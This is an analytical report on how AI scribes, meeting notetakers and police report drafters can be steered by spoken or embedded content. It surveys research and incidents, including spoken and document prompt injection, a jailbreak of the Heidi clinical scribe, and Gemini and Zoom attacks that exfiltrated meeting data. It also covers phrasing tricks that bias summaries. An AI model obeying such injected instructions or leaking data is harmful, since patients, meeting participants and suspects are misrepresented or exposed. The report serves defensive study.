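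Transcription also turns speech into text, the form in which models seem most likely to follow injected instructions. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same documents with the same injected instructions, once as text and once as synthetic speech with no transcript. The models had to answer questions about each document, and an attack counted as successful if the model tried to use a software tool named in the injection. For GPT-Audio-Mini, the success rate was 27.3% with text and 1.3% with speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, it was 50.5% with text and 15.8% with speech. The models could still answer most of the questions from the speech, so they had understood it.

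Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to training, where models mostly receive instructions as text and recordings as material to transcribe or describe. Their evidence comes from images. After they trained three models on harmless instructions shown as pictures, the models became 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to obey injected instructions in pictures. Training on spoken instructions, as with Voxtral, might well close the gap for sound too.

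The results suggest that a two-step scribe could be more exposed to a plain spoken instruction than one that processes sound directly, contrary to the usual intuition that processing sound directly is riskier. This part of the study covered only two models, and Zhang and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Their text versions were also documents with the original formatting, not transcripts of conversation, so the comparison does not quite match the choice a scribe vendor faces. The direct design is also open to computed sound aimed at the audio-language model.

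An audio-language model can respond to speech it was asked to transcribe, even when nobody is attacking it. *Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025) reports tests in which models received spoken questions along with a typed request to transcribe them. Several models tried to answer the questions instead, which pushed the word error rate above 100% in some tests. Their developers had specialized these experimental models for question answering. The models had learned to respond to speech, and the typed request did not override that training.

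Chen and colleagues point out that sound can be both data and an instruction to an audio-language model. A voice assistant can partly avoid this problem by taking instructions only from its owner's voice, as Liu and colleagues assume in their work on assistants. A documentation system cannot discard the other voices, because it has to record the patient's answers or the witness's account.

### The robot that followed a garbled instruction

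Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, used a simulated wheeled robot to test whether poor transcription protects a model by keeping spoken instructions from reaching it. A microphone channel fed speech to a small version of Whisper, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned the transcript into movement. Dorzhiev used synthetic speech to voice three versions of an instruction that would send the robot to the wrong zone. Whisper transcribed each clip once, and the model received each transcript 30 times.

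The worst transcript had a word error rate of 91.7%, but the robot still followed the planted instruction in 29 of 30 runs. The remaining run failed only because the model's reply arrived too late. The robot followed the instruction in every run with the other two versions.

The words for the action and the destination survived transcription despite an error rate of 91.7%. Most of what Whisper lost was markup and punctuation, and the scoring exaggerated the damage. Another clip had an error rate of 16.7% although only its punctuation had changed. The result shows that a model can act on an instruction when its form is damaged but its key words survive, not that it can follow speech whose key words the recognizer missed.

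The 29 successes are also weaker evidence than they look. They came from one synthetic clip, one transcription and one model, with settings that make the model's replies vary little between runs. The audio had no room echo and no second person talking.

Dorzhiev tested a robot controller, not a documentation system. The controller was designed to take incoming words as commands and turn them into movement. A drafting model has standing instructions to describe what people said. That should make it less likely to obey a remark in the transcript, although the robot study cannot show by how much.

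Dorzhiev's typed tests suggest that the choice of model also matters. In all 100 runs, two of the five models ignored an undisguised order to drop their earlier instructions, but they obeyed in all 100 when formatting made the order look like part of the system's own input. Speech would remove most of that formatting, so it might protect those two models. The audio test used only DeepSeek, where the typed original of the garbled instruction had worked in 61 of 100 runs, and losing the formatting did not protect that model.

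### Tests on real documentation products

Short searches found no public test of spoken instructions on a deployed ambient scribe or meeting notetaker. The searches did not cover police report drafters, so a test of one of those may exist.

The closest public test of a deployed scribe used typed input rather than speech. Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that the security company Mindgard tested Heidi, an Australian scribe that 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff use in New Zealand's emergency departments. Mindgard's tester, acting as an ordinary user, got the scribe to rewrite its standing instructions. The scribe then offered diagnoses, which it was not supposed to do, and gave dangerous advice that it should have refused to give.

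Heidi's head of security replied that a user had to manipulate the scribe deliberately, in their own session, and then choose to act on the result. The company said it had already found and fixed the problem, and Health New Zealand called it a minor issue confined to the test session. Green reports that both said the test exposed no patient data.

The company's reply is reasonable for typed input, since a doctor who tricks their own scribe mostly harms their own notes. It would be less reassuring for speech, because a patient's words enter the doctor's session without the doctor choosing to include them. Mindgard's test gives no evidence that a patient could get the same result by talking.

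Another Mindgard finding, available only secondhand, is closer to a patient changing a record. It concerns Doctronic, an AI system that deals with patients directly, unlike an ambient scribe, and refers some cases to human clinicians. According to the news aggregator Briefly, Mindgard was able to manipulate Doctronic into putting false recommendations, which could include altered prescription doses, in the notes it hands over. Because the notes outlast the conversation, a clinician might later read a false recommendation without seeing how it got there.

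HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (July 2026) is the most serious account of a compromised scribe. In autumn 2025, a researcher at the security company noticed their own doctor using a widely adopted scribe. The company's team found a way to compromise it within two hours of starting to examine it. The attack began with an instruction hidden in a document that a clinician might import, such as a referral letter. The scribe's model followed the instruction and produced output that exploited a flaw in the software that created PDFs. An attacker could then have reached the vendor's passwords and access keys, along with two weeks of consultation transcripts.

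HiddenLayer says the scribe documented visits for more than two million patients a week. The vendor listed several security and privacy certifications, none of which required protection against prompt injection. HiddenLayer sells defenses against this kind of attack, and it doesn't name the vendor, which makes its account hard for outsiders to check. Despite the title, HiddenLayer reports no malicious use.

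The instructions in this case came through files, not speech. An imported document can carry long, exact text that the clinician never sees, including computer code. Speech is audible, and transcription would probably spoil anything that depended on exact characters. The case does suggest that the drafting model in a popular scribe followed instructions in its source material. A transcript is source material too, but it is still unknown whether that model would have followed instructions in one.

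### When the system can do more than write

When a drafting model that can only write text obeys a remark, the direct result is a changed draft. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) describes an example from email, in which a researcher used hidden text to make Google's Gemini show a false security alert in its summary of a message. The summary did nothing to any account, so any harm depended on a reader believing the alert. Similarly, the harm from a false sentence in a clinical note depends on somebody signing it and somebody else relying on it.

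A system that can send messages, place orders or update records may cause harm before anyone reads the draft. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports an attack in which text in a calendar invitation made Gemini create a new calendar event that leaked summaries of private meetings, without any action by the victim.

Meeting software is moving in the same direction. PromptArmor's *Attacker Takes Over Zoom AI* describes a Zoom assistant that can run code and access a user's connected services. In the demonstration, a malicious add-on used the assistant to extract meeting transcripts and messages while the user received a normal-looking weekly report. The attack could continue after the user pressed stop and closed Zoom.

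PromptArmor, which sells security services, says hidden instructions in an email could start the same attack, but the demonstration used the add-on. Neither the Gemini nor the Zoom attack used speech, but a model that obeyed a spoken instruction would have the same tools available.

The damage therefore depends heavily on what the system has permission to do. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, and relays a proposal that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the material. Applied strictly, that rule would stop an ambient scribe from ordering even a blood test on its own, because every transcript contains the patient's words and patients can't order their own tests. A draft order that waits for the doctor's approval is closer to a sentence in a note.

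The published success rates for audio injection mostly concern actions. Liu and colleagues gave their test agents more than 50 simulated tools and recorded which ones they tried to use. They warn that an attempt in these tests does not show that a real product would carry out the same action. Zhang and colleagues also counted attempts to use a tool. A scribe that can only draft text has no tool to misuse, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a spoken remark would change a note. A small change of wording may well be easier to cause than an unauthorized payment, but these experiments did not measure changes of wording.

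Scribes are also gaining access to more information. Khozam, the chief pharmacy information officer at two NHS trusts in Essex, writes in *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* that products that once only transcribed now "listen + read + draft". Khozam warns that a vendor may give the software broader access to records than the clinician using it has. An injected instruction could then expose information that neither the patient nor the clinician has permission to see.

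A drafting model that reads the record can also carry a changed sentence into later drafts. If a clinician signs a false statement and the system stores it without marking it as AI-generated, the model may then use it as an established fact. Khozam recommends tagging every AI-drafted passage with what produced it, when and from what material, so that staff who discover a fault can find all the records it affected.

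## Phrasing that gives a statement extra weight in a summary

A speaker can influence what the software writes without giving it an instruction. Even a drafting model that ignores every spoken instruction has to leave out most of an hour's conversation, and the wording of a remark may affect whether it stays in. The AI summarization optimization that Evron and Schneier predict depends on this selection.

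They compare it with search-engine optimization, in which website owners write partly for readers and partly for the programs that rank pages. People later consult a meeting summary as if it were impartial evidence, so participants have a similar reason to speak partly for the notetaker.

The essay names several salience cues. A speaker can use a label that matches one of the summary's headings, such as "key takeaway" or "action item". They can repeat a point, keep it short, or contrast it with something they want to play down, as when a manager sets efficiency gains against a temporary cost overrun. They can also make the point early in the meeting or when the discussion moves to a new topic. Colleagues would find it hard to object to any of this because it is ordinary business speech.

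People seem to speak differently when a notetaker is present. Shadow AI Watch cites a Fellow.ai survey in which 84% of respondents said so. Fortune (2026) reports a study by Read AI and an organizational behavior expert in which non-managers spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded meetings. Fellow.ai and Read AI both sell notetakers, and neither result shows anyone trying to steer a summary.

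### How a summarizer chooses what to keep

An ordinary drafting model selects content as it writes, not in a separate step, so there is no list of rejected content to inspect. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a research system that makes the selection visible.

The system uses a language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, to extract separate facts from the transcript. The model labels each fact as a decision, action item, insight or context, and scores its relevance from 1 to 10. Decisions get 9 or 10, key insights 7 or 8, supporting context 4 to 6, and background 1 to 3. The system keeps about 40% of the facts on average. A 250-token summary contains about nine high-scoring facts and about twelve others as supporting context.

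If a speaker labels a preference as a decision, the model might score it 9 instead of 5, though Kirstein and colleagues did not test this. The label's effect could be more direct in a commercial notetaker, because the vendor's instructions may ask for a section headed "Action items", and a remark that already contains those words easily matches that heading.

Repetition works less simply. When several facts overlap, the system merges them and keeps the highest score:

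score of merged fact = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

If a speaker makes the same point three times and the model scores the three versions 5, 6 and 8, the merged fact scores 8. The scores aren't added together, but each repetition gives the speaker another chance at a high score.

Other products may treat repetition differently. Granola's *Automated meeting summaries* describes software that flags moments partly by how often a topic comes up. Wispr Flow's *Why AI meeting summaries miss what mattered* objects that summaries favor repeated phrases and the topics discussed longest, although the decisive line is often short and said once. Neither company gives data, and Wispr Flow offers its own notetaker as the remedy.

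A statement's topic probably matters more than how often it occurs. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined summaries of different lengths, including summaries of clinical trials. Even ten-word summaries of the trials usually gave the study's focus and the condition treated, while statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How common a type of information was across the trial reports did not by itself predict whether a summary included it. This result is about frequency across many documents, so it doesn't show what happens when one person repeats a point in a single meeting.

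Kirstein and colleagues' system also filters out fillers like "mm-hmm" and hedged statements, such as those that begin "maybe we should". This removes a lot of noise, but many polite people hedge when they object, so their objections could be removed too. In human checks, the extraction step preserved relevant content, so serious losses may be rare in that system. An ordinary drafting model could also give firm statements more weight, even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

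A remark's position can matter because a language model processes the transcript in order. An early remark is available while the model processes everything that follows, and a late remark is close to the point where the summary begins. Training may also teach a model to favor the opening, since news articles usually put the most important facts first. That preference suits a news summarizer better than a notetaker.

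### Tests of position

Most of the relevant measurements concern a statement's position in the source. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) tested models of the GPT-4o generation on news, scientific articles and other long texts. It measured faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary says, and generally found it lowest for material in the middle of the source.

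They then moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end. On one collection of scientific texts, GPT-4o's faithfulness score was 67.6 with the important documents first, 62.1 with them in the middle and 68.2 with them last. On inputs averaging about 88,000 words, the scores were 62.7, 66.5 and 84.6, so faithfulness was lowest with the important documents first and much higher with them last. An hour-long meeting runs to perhaps 10,000 words, which is much closer to the length of the shorter inputs.

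Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied a setting closer to a meeting in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. They had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. A different model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers scored how closely it matched the original speech. If the summary left out a speaker, there was nothing to reconstruct and the score fell to about zero. Human annotators judged 96% of a sample of reconstructions accurate.

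The researchers fitted a curve to the scores. If x is a speech's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and μ is its expected score, the curve for Claude Sonnet 4 is

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x².

Putting x = 0, 0.5 and 1 into the published equations gives these expected scores:

| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
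| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Speaking in the middle is a disadvantage with four of the five models, while GPT-5 shows only a mild decline. Both Claude models favor the opening speakers, and the two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favor the closing ones. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias.

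Some of the pattern may be justified, because people who open and close a parliamentary debate often have formal roles, such as presenting a report or replying for the European Commission, and a human summarizer might also give them more space. But the pattern changed when Cunningham and colleagues kept the speeches in the same order and altered only the method, having the models summarize each speech separately, combine the results by theme and then write the final summary. Claude Sonnet 4's expected score for speeches in the middle rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while its score for those at the start fell from 0.46 to 0.38. At least part of the pattern therefore came from the summarization method.

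Phone calls show a much weaker effect. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tested 20 models on 2,500 real customer-service calls. The summaries drew on 97.9% of the parts of a call, on average, although they gave too much space to the early parts. To measure the imbalance, the researchers compared the share of the call in each part, P, with the share of the summary that came from it, Q:

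gap = ½ Σ |P − Q|

The average gap was 0.161, so about 16% of the summary's content would have to come from a different part of the call to match the original balance. A part counts as covered if the summary uses anything from it, so a particular remark can still be missing even with 97.9% coverage. Customer calls usually have two speakers and one problem to solve, unlike many meetings.

The same study checked whether summaries preserved the fact that somebody had repeated something, such as a customer restating a complaint. The summaries covered only 61.6% of the kinds of repetition in the calls. This doesn't test Evron and Schneier's argument, because it doesn't show whether a repeated point was more likely to appear in a summary than one made once.

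Across all 15 features that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured, imbalance grew as summaries got shorter, with a correlation of 0.72. A cue therefore probably affects a notetaker's three-bullet summary more than a two-page one.

Newer models also seem to leave out less. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes tests at Cisco on 114 meetings. GPT-4.1-mini's summaries covered 80.4% of the points on a reference list, and GPT-5.1's covered 94.2%. In the 22 internal company meetings, which had about 36 points each, GPT-4.1-mini missed about six points per meeting and GPT-5.1 missed one or two. If a summary includes nearly everything, a cue can't do much to get a statement included, though it could still move the statement to the top.

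These figures might understate the omissions that matter most here. Two language models drafted the reference lists, so a quiet objection that both overlooked would not count as missing. People reviewed the lists for the company meetings, but not for the others.

Summaries also omit the middle of short conversations, so length alone doesn't explain the omissions. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had people annotate Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, none longer than 20 turns. The model missed at least one turn in 29.7% of the summaries, most often one from the middle.

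To exploit position, a participant would have to know which model the notetaker used and how the vendor had set it up. *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics* (Rowe, 2026) calls these weaknesses "systematic and learnable". The parliamentary results suggest they are less learnable than that, because the best moment to speak with one model is mediocre with another.

### What a controlled test would measure

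Evron and Schneier write that research confirms their argument, but they report no experiment of their own on meetings. They cite findings that early summarization models favored sentences resembling a summary, and that models favor the opening of news stories and neglect the middle of transcripts. They also cite research on instructions hidden in text, which is a different problem from emphasis. The evidence that position matters is reasonable, although the effect varies by model. The evidence on labels, contrast and repetition in meetings is much thinner, and the claim that people will learn to use them is a prediction.

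A proper test needs meetings in which the researchers already know what happened. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), at the notetaker company Otter, generated meetings that could be used this way. Their collection, *OSynth*, has 570 hours of simulated meetings based on a known set of projects, decisions and tasks. People asked to pick the synthetic excerpt from a pair were right only 56% of the time. OSynth hasn't been used to test cues, but a researcher could take one of its meetings and make a second version that differed only in how one person phrased one point.

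The facts, the speakers, the model and its standing instructions would stay the same, as would the position of the point, except in a test of timing. Repetition also makes the transcript longer, so testing it needs a control for length. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) repeated key sentences from a scientific abstract in one condition and random sentences in another, to separate the effect of repeating something important from the effect of extra text.

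A model can write a different summary each time, so a single pair of summaries would prove little. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) measures an item's importance by how many of five summaries mention it. A test of cues could likewise count how many summaries include the emphasized statement and, just as importantly, how many include whatever disagreed with it. It should also record whether each summary moved the statement under a prominent heading and whether it kept the attribution.

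Human note-takers respond to emphasis too, so they should summarize both versions. If S is the share of software summaries that include the statement and H is the share of human ones, the effect that belongs to the software is

(S with cue − S without) − (H with cue − H without).

Suppose a label raises a statement's inclusion rate from 50% to 80% in the software's summaries and from 60% to 70% in the human ones. The increase is 30 percentage points for the software and 10 for the humans, so the excess is 20. An excess near zero would mean that summarization optimization was no different from speaking clearly.

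The researchers should score the summaries against the known facts rather than ask another model which of two summaries is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judging model. A test of position effects would be of little use if the order of the summaries also affected their scores.

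### When clear speech becomes distortion

One reply is that good speakers already do this. A reader of *AI Summarization Optimization*, the version of the essay on the blog Schneier on Security, points out in a comment that people kept statements short and repeated them long before AI, because they wanted colleagues to remember them. Another commenter, who took minutes at quarrelsome faculty meetings for years, stated the takeaway, key points and action items aloud at the end of each item, and there was then little argument about the minutes. The commenter now does the same with Zoom's AI summary.

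The reply is right about most signposting, and employees shouldn't have to avoid emphasis to prove they're honest. Emphasis becomes a problem when it leads the summary to include one person's point and omit something readers need to understand the decision.

In a hypothetical meeting, two museum colleagues, Marta and Owen, discuss a new online ticket-booking page. Marta opens by saying the key takeaway is that the page goes live on Monday. Halfway through, Owen says maybe they should wait, because the page charged two school groups twice during testing. Marta says she hears him, moves on to the posters, and ends by repeating that the page goes live on Monday. The AI summary lists the Monday launch as the key takeaway and the posters as Marta's task, but omits the double charges.

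Every sentence in that summary is accurate, but a competent human minute-taker would have included Owen's objection. He gave a specific reason that was directly relevant to the decision, and nobody answered it. Anyone who reads the summary will think the launch was uncontroversial.

Marta's phrasing may have kept Owen's objection out of the summary. One way to test this is to run the same meeting through the same notetaker without her label and repetition. If the objection then appeared, her phrasing was the cause. If it was still missing, the cause might be his hesitant wording, its place in the middle, or a summary that was too short. Marta may just be an organized speaker, but a colleague trying to bury the objection could have produced the same record.

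The verdict would change if the story were slightly different. If Owen had checked his notes and found that a developer fixed the fault last week, leaving it out would be reasonable. If the summary had put the Monday launch first and Owen's concern underneath, Marta's emphasis would have had an appropriate effect. If Marta had said that they both agreed on Monday, her statement would have been false, and a faithful summary would have attributed it to her. Summaries often fail to do this. In 20.8% of those that Ramnath and colleagues examined, a speaker's claim appeared as fact.

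In the faculty minute-taker's method, unlike Marta's, the commenter restates the takeaways if the majority disagrees. This safeguard works well when the minute-taker has misjudged the group's view, but it does less for a lone objector, whose point may be valid even if the majority is happy to leave it out.

### Responses, and the summary as the official account

Evron and Schneier expect three kinds of response. Colleagues may put social pressure on people who obviously phrase their remarks to influence the summary. Organizations may assess risks and restrict access before meetings, watch for such phrasing during them, and audit the summaries afterwards. Vendors may change the software, for instance by discounting stock phrases or weighting statements by speaker.

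Social pressure seems the weakest of these. The essay's example is the angry reaction on Reddit after researchers secretly deployed AI bots in a debating forum. The bots were clearly deceptive once people knew about them, whereas "the key takeaway is" could come from a manipulator or from someone who picked up the phrase in meetings. Automatic detection has the same difficulty, since it would probably flag the faculty minute-taker before it flagged a subtle manipulator.

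Rowe argues that organizations should concentrate on the incentives. Whoever wrote and circulated the notes has always had power over the accepted account of what a meeting decided, and the software has automated that power. Rowe therefore favors making staff aware of how summaries favor some contributions, and having policies that address why people would want to game them. This is sensible, but colleagues used to know who took the minutes and could complain to that person. With an AI summary, nobody in the room may know why something was left out.

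Another commenter on Schneier on Security makes one of the simplest proposals, which is to require participants to review the notes before the meeting ends. Owen could notice within seconds that his objection was missing, while both people still remembered it. A manager who reads only the summary the next day wouldn't know about the objection. In the Software Finder survey of 1,000 professionals, 41% reported missing important context that an AI notetaker had failed to capture, but the survey doesn't show how often a speaker's phrasing caused the omission.

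Leaving an objection out of a summary can change who gets blamed. Reworked gives the example of a summary that describes a team as "aligned on next steps" and omits the person who disagreed. If schools complain about double charges, the museum's director may conclude from the summary that Owen knew about the launch and raised no concern. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* reports that lawyers now treat AI meeting records as potential evidence, so the summary could also have consequences outside the museum. A full transcript would help Owen if the museum had kept one and someone checked it.

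The omission can also spread to later records. Porada and colleagues tested systems that received their own summaries and task lists from earlier meetings as background for the next one. This produced small improvements on several measures, so vendors have a reason to adopt it. But if a notetaker received the first summary as background for Marta and Owen's next meeting, that background would include the Monday launch and omit the double charges, so they would look like a new problem if Owen raised them again.

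## Police reports drafted from body camera audio

The officer who signs a police report is usually also the person heard most clearly on the recording used to draft it. Officers wear the microphone, and they ask the questions, repeat the answers and talk to colleagues. Suspects, witnesses and bystanders stand further away, and none of them reviews the draft, so the risk of distortion depends heavily on who is speaking.

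### How Draft One writes a report

When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads to Axon's evidence storage, where software transcribes it. About five minutes later the officer can request a draft, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The drafting model writes in the first person, as the officer, unless the department chooses otherwise. The software also adds the officer's name and rank and the date of the recording.

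Axon's *A closer look at Draft One* describes the drafting step as summarizing all the dialogue as a police narrative. Axon instructs Draft One not to guess details that nobody spoke aloud, such as a suspect's height, so the draft has bracketed blanks in their place. An officer who tries to submit a report with a blank still in it gets an error message.

The blanks are a sensible guard against invented details, but they appear only where the transcript lacks information. If the wrong voice supplies a detail, the model fills the space with it and leaves no blank.

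Axon has also turned down a setting that one of its managers, speaking to Murphy and O'Brien, called the "creativity dial". Lowering it makes a model favor its most probable wording, which should reduce embellishment. But a model that follows the transcript closely will also follow any television speech or lies the transcript contains.

The rest of the instructions are not public. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) cites an Axon executive's description of a "law enforcement layer" that specifies what a good report looks like and what to leave out. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that this layer could include an order never to portray the officer as violating the Constitution. Outsiders have no way to check, according to Stanley, who doesn't claim that the layer contains such an order.

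Axon says that 24 experts, including district attorneys, rated Draft One reports equal to officers' own in completeness and neutrality, and better in terminology and coherence. This is a vendor's study, and its good coherence scores don't rule out errors about who spoke, because a sentence taken from the wrong speaker can still be coherent.

### What the product takes in now

Police departments were still using Draft One in October 2026. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) names Portage, Michigan, as one of several departments using it in that state. Since its launch in 2024, the product has changed mostly by accepting more kinds of input.

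If the department permits it, an officer can now generate one draft from several officers' recordings, according to Axon's *What's new with Draft One*. The software accepts any playable audio or video file in the evidence system, so the source might also be a witness's phone video. In spring 2026, Axon (2026) added a step that analyzes the chosen recordings and prompts the officer for missing details, including what they did and why. In departments that use Axon's records system, the draft also draws on whatever the officer has already typed into the report form, according to the May 2026 edition of the guide.

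A first-person report can therefore contain things that the reporting officer never saw or heard. That officer might have been in the back yard while a colleague's camera recorded a conversation at the front door. A careful draft would identify which officer heard what, but in its description Axon promises only "one cohesive narrative".

Axon's documents are inconsistent about which languages Draft One supports. The May guide says that it supports only English and advises officers to translate aloud at the scene. Axon's 2025 article on new features says the software can write an English report from mixed Spanish and English speech. The guide may be out of date. When an officer translates aloud, the draft relies on the officer's version of what a witness said, and a mistranslation would look like the witness's own statement.

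Draft One still works from audio, and Axon lists "audio-only input" among its features. The company also tried having a model describe the video but dropped the idea before launch. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told Murphy and O'Brien that some of the responses were not "overtly racist" but were insensitive in other ways.

Code Four, a startup founded in 2025, does use video. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) describes this as the main difference between the two products. In principle, video could help a great deal with stray speech, for example by showing that a voice came from a television or that the object in a man's hand was a phone.

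Drafting from video also gives the software more to misjudge. Code Four can track tone and sentiment, and the executive director of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Park Record that AI may misread people's faces and body language, especially those of minorities. A video-based draft might call a suspect hostile because of his expression, which an audio-only draft would leave for the officer to describe.

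### The officer who turned into a frog

The Utah frog report is the best-known error in an AI-drafted police report, but the two original accounts of it don't match.

In December 2025, FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* described a draft police report from Heber City in which an officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Keel of the Heber City police explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. The department was testing both Code Four and Draft One at the time, and the article doesn't make clear which one wrote the draft.

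According to the Park Record, the draft came from a different department, and people were already discussing it in October. Late that month, Heber City police chief Parker Sever told the city council about a report from West Jordan, where his son-in-law is an officer. Sever recalled that it read like an officer's own work until it described the officer turning into a frog and a magic book granting wishes. He said the television had been showing "like, 'Harry Potter'".

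Heber City's trial of Draft One was about a week old on November 10, so the story Sever told in October almost certainly didn't come from it. Either software used by two Utah departments made nearly the same mistake within a few months, or the town and film in a single story changed as people repeated it. The details are similar enough to suggest the second explanation, but Keel's version deserves some weight because he was talking about his own department and named the film.

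Later coverage doesn't help decide between the two accounts, because Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* and Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) both repeat the FOX 13 version. Neither original article reproduces the draft.

In both versions, dialogue from a television entered a draft police report as something that had happened at the scene. Speech recognition may have worked perfectly, since the words were spoken within range of the microphone. The failure came afterwards, when nothing separated the film's dialogue from the speech of people in the room and the drafting model turned that dialogue into events. If Code Four produced the Heber City draft, having the video didn't prevent the error.

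The police noticed the error, which was easy to spot because the sentence described something impossible. If the television had been playing a crime drama, the draft could have included a threat or a weapon, and an officer reading quickly might have missed it. When FOX 13 watched the department test the software again with a staged traffic stop, the draft was fairly normal but still needed corrections.

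### A remark the officer did not remember

Murphy and O'Brien describe a more ordinary example from Oklahoma City in 2024. Sergeant Matt Gilmore and his police dog had spent nearly an hour searching for a group of suspects. Draft One produced a report in eight seconds, using everything the microphone had picked up, including radio chatter. The report included the color of the car the suspects had run from, which another officer had mentioned but Gilmore didn't remember hearing.

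Gilmore called the report 100% accurate and better than he could have written. It included the color of a car, which could help to find the suspects and which a report written from memory would have left out. A sergeant in Heber City likewise told the Park Record that officers typing their own reports remember only the key facts.

However, the default statement that officers sign describes the report as an accurate representation of "my recollection of the reported events", and Gilmore did not recall this one. He could play the recording to confirm that his colleague had mentioned a color, but that wouldn't tell him whether the colleague was right.

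Murphy and O'Brien don't quote the draft's sentence about the car, and its wording matters. If it said that another officer had described the car, it was faithful, and a reader would know whom to ask. If it gave the color without a source, Gilmore signed as fact something he had learned from the software. He could also come to believe he had known it all along, since memory is easy to change. Stanley argues for this reason that officers should give their own account before they see any recording. The officer's memory is separate evidence from the video, and a draft made from the video can overwrite that memory.

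### What an officer says for the record

Officers know that the camera is recording, and many now know that a model will draft a report from the audio. In 2024, when there was little experience with these products, EFF asked what would happen if an officer said aloud, "the suspect has a gun", and suggested three ways the software might write this up.

| Wording in the report | What a reader would conclude | What the audio supports |
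|---|---|---|
| "I saw the suspect produce a weapon" | The officer watched the suspect draw a weapon | Neither the seeing nor the drawing |
| "The suspect was armed" | The gun is an established fact | Only that the officer said so |
| "I said aloud that the suspect has a gun" | The officer made this statement at the time | All of it |

EFF raised this as a question and didn't test it. The recording fully supports only the third wording, but that wording makes an awkward police report, because a reader wants to know what the officer saw. The honest solution is for the officer to add that. A short draft makes the problem worse, since a model fitting an incident into 200 words may drop "I said aloud that" to save space.

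EFF was also worried about officers who deliberately say false things. Its example is an officer who shouts "Stop resisting!" during an arrest. The shout is sometimes justified, but EFF says it has often misrepresented what was happening, and it can lead to more force or more serious charges. This practice is older than AI drafting. But an officer who falsely typed "the suspect was resisting" would be lying in their own words, while one who accepts an AI draft can say the software misunderstood a chaotic recording.

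How well that excuse works depends on which records are kept. A later EFF investigation, published in 2025, found no record showing whether a false statement in a report came from the officer or the AI. Axon has since offered departments the option of keeping the original drafts. The body camera recording also limits the excuse. If the officer's own voice says that the suspect has a gun, blaming the transcription will fail as soon as someone plays the recording. If the officer shouts "Stop resisting!", the audio proves only that the officer shouted it, and the video may show too little to settle whether the suspect was resisting.

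Officers could also benefit from other people's speech. In Stanley's example, an officer searches somebody without legal grounds. US law requires the grounds to exist when the search begins, so what the officer finds or learns later doesn't count. Suppose the microphone picked up a background voice mentioning drugs, but the officer never heard it. If the draft includes the remark before the search, the report appears to give the officer a reason that he didn't have at the time.

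In this example, the officer only has to leave the sentence in. Nobody at the scene has to say anything false or play anything to the microphone. Stanley gives no real case. An officer could already do something similar by watching the footage before writing, but the software makes it easier because the officer doesn't have to look for the remark. An honest officer might sign the same report without noticing the problem, as Gilmore's experience with the car suggests.

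### The case for narration

Because a microphone can't pick up injuries, gestures or the smell of alcohol, Axon advises officers to "narrate out loud" throughout a call, explaining what they observe and decide. Mike Collier, the assistant police chief in Portage, told the Daily Press that this makes reports more accurate and officers better at their jobs.

Spoken observations also have checks that a report typed at the end of a shift lacks. An officer who describes a broken window on arrival puts that description on record before knowing how the case will turn out. Anyone nearby can hear it and object, and the camera may be pointing at the window.

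Axon also recommends that officers repeat what people tell them, especially in noisy places, because the camera "always hears your words best". This is useful where Draft One performs poorly. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that Draft One didn't work well in the city's bar district because of the noise, and Stanley cites customer reports that it performs worse in loud places and when radio chatter interrupts.

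Echoing also gives the officer's version an advantage. Suppose a man outside a bar says he put his hand on someone's shoulder, and the officer repeats it as "so you grabbed him". The man says no, but a passing bus drowns out his answer. The transcript then contains a clear "so you grabbed him" and nothing to contradict it. The draft would be the same whether the officer misheard or wanted a stronger statement.

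Clear speech doesn't guarantee an accurate record either. Techdirt relays a Forbes report that officers in Lafayette, Indiana, complained about Form One, an Axon tool that fills in the fields of report forms. They said it got names and license plates wrong even when these were stated clearly in the footage. Axon replied that the department had early access to the tool. This is weak evidence about Draft One, which is a different product, but a draft that takes information from the form could repeat its mistakes.

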